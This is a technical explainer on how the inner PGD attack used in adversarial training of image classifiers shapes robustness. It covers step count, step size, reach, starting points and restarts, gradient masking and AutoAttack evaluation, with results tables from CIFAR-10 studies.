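# How the attack used during adversarial training shapes a model's robustness

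## What is the inner attack, and what are its settings?

Adversarial training is a method of making a classifier resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes deliberately chosen to make the model give a wrong answer. To a person, the altered input looks much like the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 95.2% of the test images correctly, but only 3.5% when an attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

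Adversarial training defends a model by running an attack at every training step. The attack alters the images, and the model then learns to give the altered images their original labels. This attack is called the inner attack, or training attack, and its settings affect how robust the finished model becomes.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each input with the worst loss that any permitted change to the input could cause:

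$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input and y is its correct label. 𝔼 is the average over pairs (x, y) from the data distribution 𝒟. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. The perturbation δ is the change to the input, and 𝒮 is the set of permitted changes. In most experiments on this subject, 𝒮 contains every perturbation that changes no pixel channel by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Researchers call this the ℓ∞ threat model. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

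The attacker maximizes the loss inside the brackets, and the trainer minimizes that worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss were low enough, it would rule out every permitted attack, known or unknown. That guarantee requires computing the maximum. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) points out that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Training therefore uses an approximation, called the inner attack.

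### The PGD update

The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. It repeats the following update K times, for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ gives, for each pixel channel, whether a small increase or decrease raises the loss, and how fast. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so each channel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly the step size α. The projection, proj, then returns the result to the nearest point of 𝒮. For the ℓ∞ threat model, this means clipping each channel of δ to the range from −ε to +ε. Implementations also clip the altered image so that every pixel keeps a valid value. PGD-K means PGD with K steps. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a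 single step of size ε from the clean input.

Suppose two pixels have clean values of 100 and 200 on the 0–255 scale. If ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2 on this scale. The attack starts from a random perturbation of +7 on the first pixel and −3 on the second.

| Step | Perturbation at the start | Signs of the gradient | After moving by 2 | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
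| 1 | (+7, −3) | (+, −) | (+9, −5) | (+8, −5) |
| 2 | (+8, −5) | (−, −) | (+6, −7) | (+6, −7) |
| 3 | (+6, −7) | (+, −) | (+8, −9) | (+8, −8) |

In the first step, the attack would push the first pixel to +9, so the projection clips it to the limit of +8. The second pixel stays within the limit and keeps its full step. In the second step, the gradient on the first pixel has changed sign, so the pixel moves back inside the limit. After three steps, both perturbations are at the limit, and the pixel values are 108 and 192.

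PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues trusted it because, in their experiments, the loss levelled off after a few steps, and runs from 100,000 random starting points ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

### One training iteration

In each iteration, the training code first applies random crops and horizontal flips to a batch of images, commonly 128. The attack draws a random perturbation within the budget for each image, then takes K steps with the weights frozen. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. The final perturbation, δ̂, goes into the loss as a constant. The optimizer computes the gradient of L(θ, x + δ̂, y) with respect to θ and updates the weights once. With K = 10, each weight update takes eleven forward and backward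 passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

Treating δ̂ as a constant calls for some justification, because a different θ would have produced a different δ̂. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, supplies it for smooth losses. If a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^{*}, y)$$

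with δ* held fixed on the right-hand side. The trainer has no need to differentiate through the K steps of the attack. Real networks do not quite meet the conditions: they contain units whose slope changes abruptly, and PGD finds local maxima only. Mądry and colleagues answer that the abrupt changes occur at a negligible set of points, and that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update still makes progress there. The loss on attacked images did fall steadily in their training runs. The argument nonetheless depends on the attack coming close to some maximum, and a weak attack may not.

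### The settings and the usual recipe

A designer can change eight settings in this procedure. The last, the example weights, acts on the attack's output instead of the attack itself.

| Setting | What it controls | Usual choice on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps, K | How often the attack moves the input | 10 |
| Step size, α | How far each step moves a pixel channel | 2/255 |
| Perturbation budget, ε | The largest total change to a pixel channel | 8/255 for every image, throughout training |
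| Starting point | Where the first step begins | A random point within the budget |
| Restarts | How many further runs the attack makes from new starting points, keeping the worst result | None |
| Attack loss | The quantity that the attack raises | Cross-entropy |
| Stopping rule | Whether the attack ends once it has fooled the model | None: all K steps run |
| Example weights | How much each attacked image counts in the weight update | Equal |

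The choices in the right-hand column give standard adversarial training, or PGD-AT. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, and by 2020 Gowal and colleagues were using ten. Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, so a pixel can cross the whole permitted range, which is 16/255 wide, from any starting point.

The recipe is still in use. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, and Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, both trained with ten steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 and described this setup as common practice. The two papers share a first author, so they are weaker evidence of a field-wide default than papers from two unrelated groups would be. Further evidence is that Wang and Liu separately reported their comparison with a rival method that raised the training budget to 10/255 late in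 training, explaining that the larger budget did not fully match the field's "default fairness setting".

Outside this benchmark setting, practice varies more. In the preprint *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained on small greyscale images of clothing with 20 attack steps, each a quarter of the budget, and weighted clean and attacked images equally in the loss. Even on CIFAR-10, the step size varies more when the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation (the ℓ2 threat model). For the same ℓ2 budget of 128/255, Gowal and colleagues used steps of 15/255, while Wang and colleagues used 32/255.

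One variant of PGD-AT recurs in nearly every comparison. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimizes the loss on the clean input plus a penalty for predictions that change under attack:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here L_CE is cross-entropy, f_θ(x) is the model's vector of class probabilities, D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), and β sets the weight of the penalty. The inner attack maximizes this penalty instead of cross-entropy.

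### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Researchers judge the result by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a specified attack has altered them within a specified budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and its robust accuracy within a budget of 8/255 was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. An attack can fail to find a harmful perturbation that exists, so each robust accuracy figure is only an upper bound on accuracy in the true worst case.

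PGD-20 was for years the usual test, and it has an obvious weakness here: it is the training attack again, with more steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size and to cross-entropy. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and needs no tuning for each new model:

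- APGD on cross-entropy is a version of PGD that begins with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls.
- APGD on a targeted difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes, using a gap between class scores that does not depend on their overall scale.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target classes.
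- Square Attack uses no gradients at all, only up to 5,000 queries to the model.

Changing the loss lowered measured robust accuracy more than adapting the step size did. Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the most reliable fixed-step version of PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy loss. APGD reduced it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the untargeted DLR loss. When Croce and Hein ran the full ensemble on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but two, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

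The choice of test can also change which training method looks best. Wang and Liu trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, with PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, a relative of TRADES that puts more emphasis on images the model gets wrong. These are their baseline results on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.92% | 50.61% | 46.74% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 51.91% | 47.62% |
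| MART | 77.93% | 53.00% | 46.70% |

MART leads PGD-AT by more than two points under PGD-20 but has no lead under AutoAttack. A gain that appears only under PGD-20 is therefore poor evidence that a new training attack has improved robustness.

AutoAttack has since become the common test of robustness, partly through RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up to compare models on fixed tasks. They also invite attacks designed against a particular model, especially when AutoAttack flags a result as suspicious. Croce and Hein had likewise presented AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

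### Gradient masking

Part of the gap between weak and strong tests comes from gradient masking, which makes a model look more robust than it is. The model's gradients vanish or point the attack in the wrong direction, so the attack fails even though harmful perturbations exist within the budget.

The simplest route to this runs through cross-entropy. Write z_i for the model's raw score (logit) for class i and p_i for the corresponding probability. The gradient that PGD follows is

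$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the model gives the correct class a probability p_y close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0 and all the terms shrink towards zero. In finite-precision arithmetic they can become exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the model's logits by a large constant can produce this state without changing any of its decisions.

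Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. The original model's gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, so 100 steps of PGD rarely fooled it. When they divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, which didn't change the model's decisions, the same attack gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Masking can also be partial. Gowal and colleagues trained a large MART model whose accuracy was 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their stronger attacks.

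### How a model can defeat its own training attack

Adversarial training can itself produce masked gradients, because the weight update lowers the loss only at the points that the inner attack reaches. Training can lower the loss there by making the model's answer stable throughout the permitted region, which is the goal of the min-max objective. It can also do so by reshaping the loss surface so that the gradient leads the attack to harmless points while harmful ones remain elsewhere in the region. Both changes reduce the training loss, so the weight update does not distinguish between them.

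In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues trained their wide network against FGSM, and it classified FGSM-altered test images more accurately (95.1%) than clean ones (90.3%). Its accuracy was 0.0% under seven steps of PGD with the same budget. The researchers attribute this to the network overfitting to the very restricted set of perturbations that a one-step attack produces. Because the perturbation depends on the true label through the gradient of the loss, the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation, an effect known as label leaking.

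The failure depends on the budget, ε. When ε is small, the loss is often close to linear across the permitted region, and FGSM lands near the points that PGD would find. At 8/255 that no longer held for their network. PGD recomputes the gradient at every new point, so a misleading slope at the start is less likely to make it fail. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD kept most of its accuracy when they attacked it with twenty steps. Too few steps can bring the problem back. Gowal and colleagues report that training with fewer than seven steps often yields masked gradients unless the designer takes special care.

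## How many steps should the training attack take, and how large should they be?

The training attack's reach is the number of steps, K, times the step size, α. This is how far a pixel channel moves if every step goes the same way and the projection never clips it. An attack that starts from the clean image needs a reach of at least ε to get to the limit of the permitted range. An attack with a random start may need twice that, because a pixel channel can begin at one limit and have to finish at the other.

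Any reach beyond this minimum lets the attack make up for steps in the wrong direction. If r of the K steps go the wrong way, the pixel's net movement is only (K − 2r)α. With the usual ten steps of 2/255, a pixel that starts at its clean value can take three wrong steps and still finish at the limit of 8/255, since (10 − 6) × 2 = 8. A pixel that starts at the opposite limit can take only one wrong step and still finish there.

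Reaching the perturbation limit matters because strong perturbations mostly lie there. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran seven steps of PGD against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, after which 86.9% of the pixel values had changed by the maximum of 8/255.

A step of 2ε or more moves each pixel to one end of its allowed range, so the attack never tests the values in between. Smaller steps measure the gradient at more points, but the attack needs more of them to cover the same distance. Designers can set the step size α by line search, learn it, or increase the number of steps K during training, but the standard recipe fixes both in advance.

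### When the reach is too short

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) give a clear example of insufficient reach, although they used PGD to test a finished model, not to train one. The model was a small neural network that classified network traffic as benign or hostile from 43 numerical features, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. They attacked it at budgets from zero to 0.30 standard deviations. PGD always took ten steps, and only the step size varied. They report the model's average accuracy across the budgets, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. FGSM, which uses the whole budget in one step, brought the average to 0.713.

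| Step size, α | Reach of ten steps | Nonzero budgets beyond that reach (of 9) | Average accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.674 |

PGD was weaker than the one-step attack at the three smallest step sizes, and became stronger once the total distance its steps could cover exceeded every budget tested. Rajhans and Khawarev instead argue that the problem occurs at small budgets, where clipping keeps PGD short of the limit. They take ten steps of 0.01 to add up to 0.30, but the correct sum is 0.10. PGD can therefore move three times as far as it needs to at a budget of 0.033, but only a third of the distance it needs at 0.30.

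The same arithmetic applies to pixels, although they conclude that the effect is specific to rescaled tabular data. Their proposed remedy, α = ε/K, gives a reach of exactly ε, which is enough only if the attack starts from the clean input and never steps in the wrong direction. The accuracies come from single runs, though they fall steadily as the reach grows.

### Training with 1 to 16 steps

The most detailed experiment on the number of attack steps in training comes from Gowal and colleagues in 2020. They trained a WRN-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and 36 million weights, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Training ran for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 128. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold halfway through and again at three-quarters. During training they measured robust accuracy under PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images and kept the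 weights that scored highest.

The final test on all 10,000 test images combined two parts of AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. The AutoAttack parts were APGD on cross-entropy and APGD on the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, each with 100 steps and five restarts. MultiTargeted took 200 steps with ten restarts. This combination is about as strong as AutoAttack. On one published model, robust accuracy was 53.38% under the combination and 53.42% on the AutoAttack leaderboard.

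They ran the experiment twice, once on CIFAR-10 alone and once on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 photographs labelled by a separate classifier. The reach in this table is calculated from their values of K and α.

| Steps, K | Step size, α | Reach | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/255 | 10/255 (1.25ε) | 70.31% | 33.48% | 76.64% | 41.79% |
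| 2 | 5/255 | 10/255 (1.25ε) | 87.84% | 47.75% | 92.34% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 10/255 (1.25ε) | 87.98% | 47.91% | 91.80% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 0.007 (1.8/255) | 14.3/255 (1.79ε) | 86.32% | 50.05% | 90.99% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 0.007 (1.8/255) | 17.9/255 (2.23ε) | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 0.007 (1.8/255) | 28.6/255 (3.57ε) | 85.90% | 51.31% | 90.73% | 58.87% |

More steps gave higher robust accuracy both with and without the extra images, and most of the improvement came from the second step. Clean accuracy began to fall after two to four steps. With the extra images, it fell from 92.34% at two steps to 90.73% at sixteen. Without them, the pattern was less regular, and the differences among eight, ten and sixteen steps are too small to interpret because clean accuracy varied by ±1.20 points across ten runs of the ten-step baseline.

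Robust accuracy varied much less across those ten runs, by ±0.23 points, or ±0.25 with the extra images. The gain of 0.51 points from ten to sixteen steps is about twice that spread. The comparison slightly favours sixteen steps, because the ten-step figure averages ten runs, while for other settings Gowal and colleagues trained two models and reported the one that did better on validation images. They describe the benefit of going beyond ten steps as not significant in one place and count it as an improvement in another. The gain was similar with the extra images, at 0.46 points, so the effect is probably real but small.

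The main weakness of the experiment is that the step size changes along with the step count. The rule was α = max(1.25ε/K, 0.007). From one step to four, this holds the reach at 10/255 and makes the steps finer. From eight to sixteen, it holds the step size fixed, so the reach grows with every added step. The jump from four steps to eight changes both. (The researchers put the gain from that jump at 2.59 points in their discussion, but their tabulated accuracies differ by 2.14.)

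At the lower settings, the reach is also rather short. The permitted range is 16/255 wide, so with a uniform random start and a reach of 10/255, a pixel has only a 62.5% chance of starting close enough to get to a given limit. The chance is 89% with eight steps and 100% with ten or sixteen. Elsewhere, Gowal and colleagues give the baseline's step size as 2/255 instead of 0.007, which would raise the reach of ten steps to 20/255 without affecting this point.

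Doubling the steps from two to four without changing the attack's reach added 0.16 points on CIFAR-10 alone, less than the variation between runs, and 1.56 points with the extra images. Doubling again to eight steps, which also extended the reach, added more than two points both with and without the extra images. Some of the apparent benefit of extra steps may therefore come from the extra reach. The experiment did not include a run with four steps of 5/255, which would have helped separate the two effects.

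### Why a short attack can fail

A short attack works well if the loss is close to linear across the permitted region. If the loss is perfectly linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, and the worst perturbation moves every pixel to the limit in the direction of the gradient's sign. A single step of size ε from the clean image finds this perturbation exactly. The attack needs more steps as the loss becomes less linear.

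Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the departure directly. Write ℓ(x) for the loss at input x. The gradient at x predicts that a perturbation δ will change the loss to ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x), where δᵀ∇ℓ(x) is the sum over all pixels of the perturbation times the slope. Their local linearity measure is the largest error in this prediction anywhere within the budget:

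$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\,\big|$$

A small γ means that the surface is nearly flat or evenly sloped, despite the measure's name suggesting the reverse. It also limits how much damage a perturbation can do beyond what the gradient reveals. By the triangle inequality,

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

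for every δ within the budget. If γ is close to zero, an attacker who knows the gradient at x knows almost everything relevant about the region.

The team trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 attack steps and a budget of 8/255, and estimated γ on the training images throughout. They then tested the networks with a multi-targeted attack of 200 steps and 20 random restarts. The last column shows Gowal and colleagues' results for the same architecture.

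| Steps in training | Approximate size of γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy in the 2020 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% | 33.48% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% | 47.75% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% | 47.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% | 50.05% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% | 51.31% |

An error of 10 is very large for cross-entropy. A model that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.3, and a loss of 10 means the correct class receives a probability of about 0.00005. In the networks trained with one or two steps, the gradient at the clean image could therefore predict almost no change in loss at a point where the model was confidently wrong.

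A short attack fails when the loss is highly curved because it relies on the slope at its current position. If the slope reverses a little further on, a large step carries the input over a peak and down the other side. A two-step attack has one more gradient to correct this. An attack with many small steps measures the slope again after each one and can follow the surface as it bends. Training with a short attack can therefore lower the loss just by bending the surface between the clean image and the harmful points.

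Qin and colleagues tested this explanation by penalizing the curvature. They trained a slightly narrower network to minimize its clean loss plus a multiple of γ, using two attack steps to find the perturbation at which the linear prediction was most wrong. Robust accuracy was 44.50%, compared with 0.0% for ordinary two-step adversarial training of the same network. Two steps can therefore be enough if something else keeps the loss surface smooth. One step was too few even with the penalty, giving a robust accuracy of 1.60%. The test is imperfect because the penalty changes both the attack's objective and the training loss.

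Two-step training collapsed in the 2019 experiment but lost only about three points relative to ten steps in the 2020 experiment. Checkpoint selection may explain part of the difference. Gowal and colleagues kept the weights with the best validation result, so a collapse late in training would not appear in their table. The unusually low clean accuracy of their one-step network (70.31%) is consistent with weights from early in training.

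Step size is another possible explanation. Qin and colleagues trained other CIFAR-10 networks in the same work with a step of 0.1, more than three times the budget, and Adam, an optimizer that rescales each pixel's gradient by its recent size. If they used the same setting here, the one- and two-step attacks would have tested little except the extremes of the permitted region.

This would also help explain why, from four steps upwards, the 2019 networks gained 0.23 points in total while the 2020 networks gained 3.40. With steps of 0.1, a four-step attack already has far more reach than it needs, so adding steps could not help by extending its reach. The 2019 networks' small gain would then support the idea that reach accounts for much of the 2020 networks' gain beyond four steps. It would not prove it, because an attack with such large steps may gain little from extra steps anyway.

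In the 2020 results, networks trained with two and four steps kept a robust accuracy of nearly 48% under strong attacks, which suggests that seven steps is not a firm minimum. Too few steps can lead to a collapse, depending on the other settings.

### Signed steps and raw gradients

PGD moves every pixel channel by the same α, so it discards information about which pixels matter most. Yang and colleagues asked why this signed step still works better than moving each pixel in proportion to its gradient.

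In a test on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with the step size tuned for each version, the signed version had moved 86.9% of pixels to the limit after seven steps. The raw version had moved only 59.1%, and many pixels were still near their starting value. The raw version also loses information whenever it clips. Suppose a pixel has a limit of 8, one update pushes it to 12, and the next update is −3. Ordinary clipping returns the pixel to 8 after the first update, so the second lowers it to 5. Without clipping in between, the two updates would have left it at 9, still above the limit.

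Their alternative, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a running total u that can exceed the limit, and clips it only to compute the gradient and to produce the final image:

$$u^{(k+1)} = u^{(k)} + \alpha\,\nabla_{\delta} L\big(\theta,\, x + \mathrm{clip}(u^{(k)}),\, y\big)$$

In the example, the total falls from 12 to 9 and the pixel stays at its limit of 8. RGD needs no extra passes through the network. The table shows the target's robust accuracy as each attack proceeds, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

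| Attack | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | After 7 steps | Pixels at the limit after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, signed steps | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.84% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| PGD, raw gradients | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.98% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.65% | 45.14% | 43.40% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

RGD's advantage over signed PGD is about ten points after one step and 0.31 points after seven. Yang and colleagues compared attacks of 5, 10 and 20 steps at a budget of 16/255, and the gap also narrowed as the number of steps increased. The choice of step direction therefore matters most when the attack takes few steps.

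One theoretical explanation for the success of signed steps comes from an analysis of networks with one hidden layer and squared-error loss. In such a network, a step can increase the loss by at most an amount that grows with the size of the change in the perturbation, and signed steps keep that change large. Because this is only an upper bound, it shows that a small change cannot increase the loss much, but not that a large change will.

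The team also trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with each attack. Replacing signed PGD with RGD raised robust accuracy by 14 to 17 points when the training attack took five steps, and by 2 to 9 points when it took ten. For the wide residual network, RGD gave almost the same robust accuracy with five steps (52.15%) as with ten (52.19%), while signed PGD gave 37.86% and 48.33%. If that result holds in general, using five steps would nearly halve the compute needed for the training attack.

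This result warrants caution because the models were tested only with PGD-10, which can overstate the robustness of a model with masked gradients. The signed-PGD baselines also look weak. The residual network trained with ten signed steps reached 38.15% robust accuracy under PGD-10, whereas the ResNet-18 that Wang and Liu trained in much the same way reached 50.61% under the longer PGD-20. Differences in network size may explain some of the gap. Without results under AutoAttack, the experiment is stronger evidence that RGD is an efficient short attack than that RGD trains more robust models.

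### What additional steps cost

Each weight update takes K + 1 passes, so the computation needed for training rises almost in proportion to the number of steps. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) reports times for training a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with two GPUs. Ordinary training took 1.2 hours, one-step adversarial training 2.9 hours and seven-step training 9.1 hours. According to the paper, the last two took 2.3 and 7.4 times as long as ordinary training, close to the factors of 2 and 8 expected from the number of passes. With eight GPUs, the seven-step run finished in 3.0 hours but used more GPU time in total.

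Even where one-step training avoided collapse, it produced different results from seven-step training. Goodwin and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation and tested with 20-step PGD with ten restarts. The one-step networks were more accurate at small test budgets, and the seven-step networks were more accurate at larger ones.

A widely used software package from Mądry's group set the default step size for multi-step attacks to α = 2.5ε/K, which gives a reach of 2.5ε for any number of steps K. With ten steps and a budget ε of 8/255, the step size is the usual 2/255. This rule would also have suited Gowal and colleagues' step-count experiment better, because it changes the number of steps without changing the reach.

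The returns from adding steps diminish quickly in that experiment. Going from four steps to eight took 80% more passes and added 2.14 points of robust accuracy. Going from eight to ten took 22% more and added 0.75 points, about three times the spread between runs. Going from ten to sixteen took 55% more and added 0.51 points. Ten steps therefore seem a reasonable choice for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, unless computation is plentiful. Using fewer steps loses little accuracy on average but is riskier, because the 2019 results show that a short attack can occasionally fail completely.

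Counting whole steps may be too crude a way to limit an attack's computation. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, observed that successive steps of an attack repeat much of the same calculation. In one late layer of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, the values entering the layer changed by 47% in the first comparison between steps and by 12% in the fourth. The changes were even smaller in an adversarially trained network.

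Their attack, Spiking-PGD, skips some of this repetition. At each step, it compares a layer's input with the input at the previous step and reuses the layer's previous output if the relative change is below a threshold. Reuse alone would cut the link between the loss and the current image, making the gradient zero, so the method passes a stored gradient back through the layer instead. With the same amount of computation, Spiking-PGD was stronger than PGD with fewer steps on all three image datasets in the study, and the difference was greatest when computation was tightly limited.

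In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs, so the attack often reused old layer outputs early on and had stopped doing so by the end. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50 and then recovered. The best clean and robust accuracies nearly matched those of PGD-AT with less than 30% of the computation, measured as the share of layer operations that the attack carried out in full. Training time may fall by considerably less than 70%, because the substitute gradient still requires work in the backward pass even where the forward pass reuses an old output.

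## Where should the attack start, and do restarts help?

The usual training methods start PGD from one of three points. The simplest is the clean image. Standard adversarial training draws each pixel channel's perturbation uniformly between −ε and +ε, which moves a channel by 4 colour levels on average when ε is 8/255. TRADES starts much closer to the clean image, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, which is about a quarter of a colour level, or roughly 3% of ε.

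Starting the attack at a uniformly random point instead of the clean image can nearly double the distance a channel has to move to reach the limit it needs. But the starting point changes each time an image is attacked, so the network can't lower its loss just by fitting the path from the clean image.

The starting point matters most when the attack takes a single step, because no later gradient can correct the first. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained networks with one-step attacks. Robust accuracy was 0.00% when the attack started from the clean input and 44.01% when it started from a uniformly random perturbation of it. However, random starts only partly remedy the collapse of one-step training. The starting point should matter much less with ten steps.

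### Why TRADES cannot start at the clean image

The obstacle lies in the divergence that the TRADES attack maximizes. Write pᵢ for the probability of class i on the altered image and qᵢ for its probability on the clean image. The gradient of the divergence with respect to the perturbation is

$$\nabla_\delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p, q) = \sum_i \Big(1 + \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}\Big)\nabla_\delta\, p_i$$

At the clean image, pᵢ equals qᵢ, so every logarithm is zero and only the sum of the ∇pᵢ remains. The probabilities always add to 1, so their gradients add to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so without noise the attack would stay at the clean image for all K steps. The penalty would then contribute nothing to the weight update, and TRADES would reduce to ordinary training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the paper that introduced TRADES, gives the zero gradient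 as the reason for adding the noise.

Such faint noise is enough because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. Close to the clean image, the divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ, where F is a matrix that measures how strongly pixel changes affect the predictions. The gradient is approximately Fδ, which is tiny when δ is tiny, but taking its sign still gives a step of full size α. The noise sets a random initial direction, and multiplying by F tilts it towards the changes that affect the predictions most. Cross-entropy doesn't need this noise because its gradient at the clean image is generally not zero.

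### 100,000 starts per image

If some starting points led to much higher losses than others, one random start could easily miss the high-loss perturbations. Mądry and colleagues tested this in their 100,000-start experiment, using five example images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Each run began at a uniformly random point and continued until the loss levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly, and they report no outliers, but they show the clustering only in histograms, without a numerical measure.

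The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The region therefore seems to contain many separate loss peaks of similar height, so Mądry and colleagues doubted that another gradient attack would do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist.

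They concluded that restarting the attack within a training batch has no benefit, since each image gets a new random start in the next epoch anyway. Over 200 epochs, an image gets 200 starts without extra computation. The weight update also needs only a perturbation whose loss is near the maximum, and any of the similarly high peaks provides one.

The experiment only partly supports this conclusion because its runs continued until the loss levelled off. A training attack stops after seven or ten steps, when the losses from different starts may still be further apart.

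### Why testing needs more starts than training

In a test with restarts, a model counts as robust on an image only if every run of the attack fails, so small differences in loss can decide the result. A two-class model makes an error when its cross-entropy exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693. If different starts lead to final losses between 0.66 and 0.70, the choice of start determines whether a test finds an error, though it hardly affects the weight update during training. If each start has an independent 5% chance of fooling the model on some image, one run will usually miss the weakness, but 20 runs have a 64% chance of finding it.

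Mądry and colleagues therefore used restarts in their MNIST tests, and *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used them in its CIFAR-10 tests.

| Model tested | Steps per run | Robust accuracy, one start | Robust accuracy, several starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% (20 starts) |
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% (20 starts) |
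| CIFAR-10, trained with PGD-7 | 20 | 45.84% | 45.53% (10 starts) |
| CIFAR-10, free adversarial training | 20 | 46.82% | 46.33% (10 starts) |

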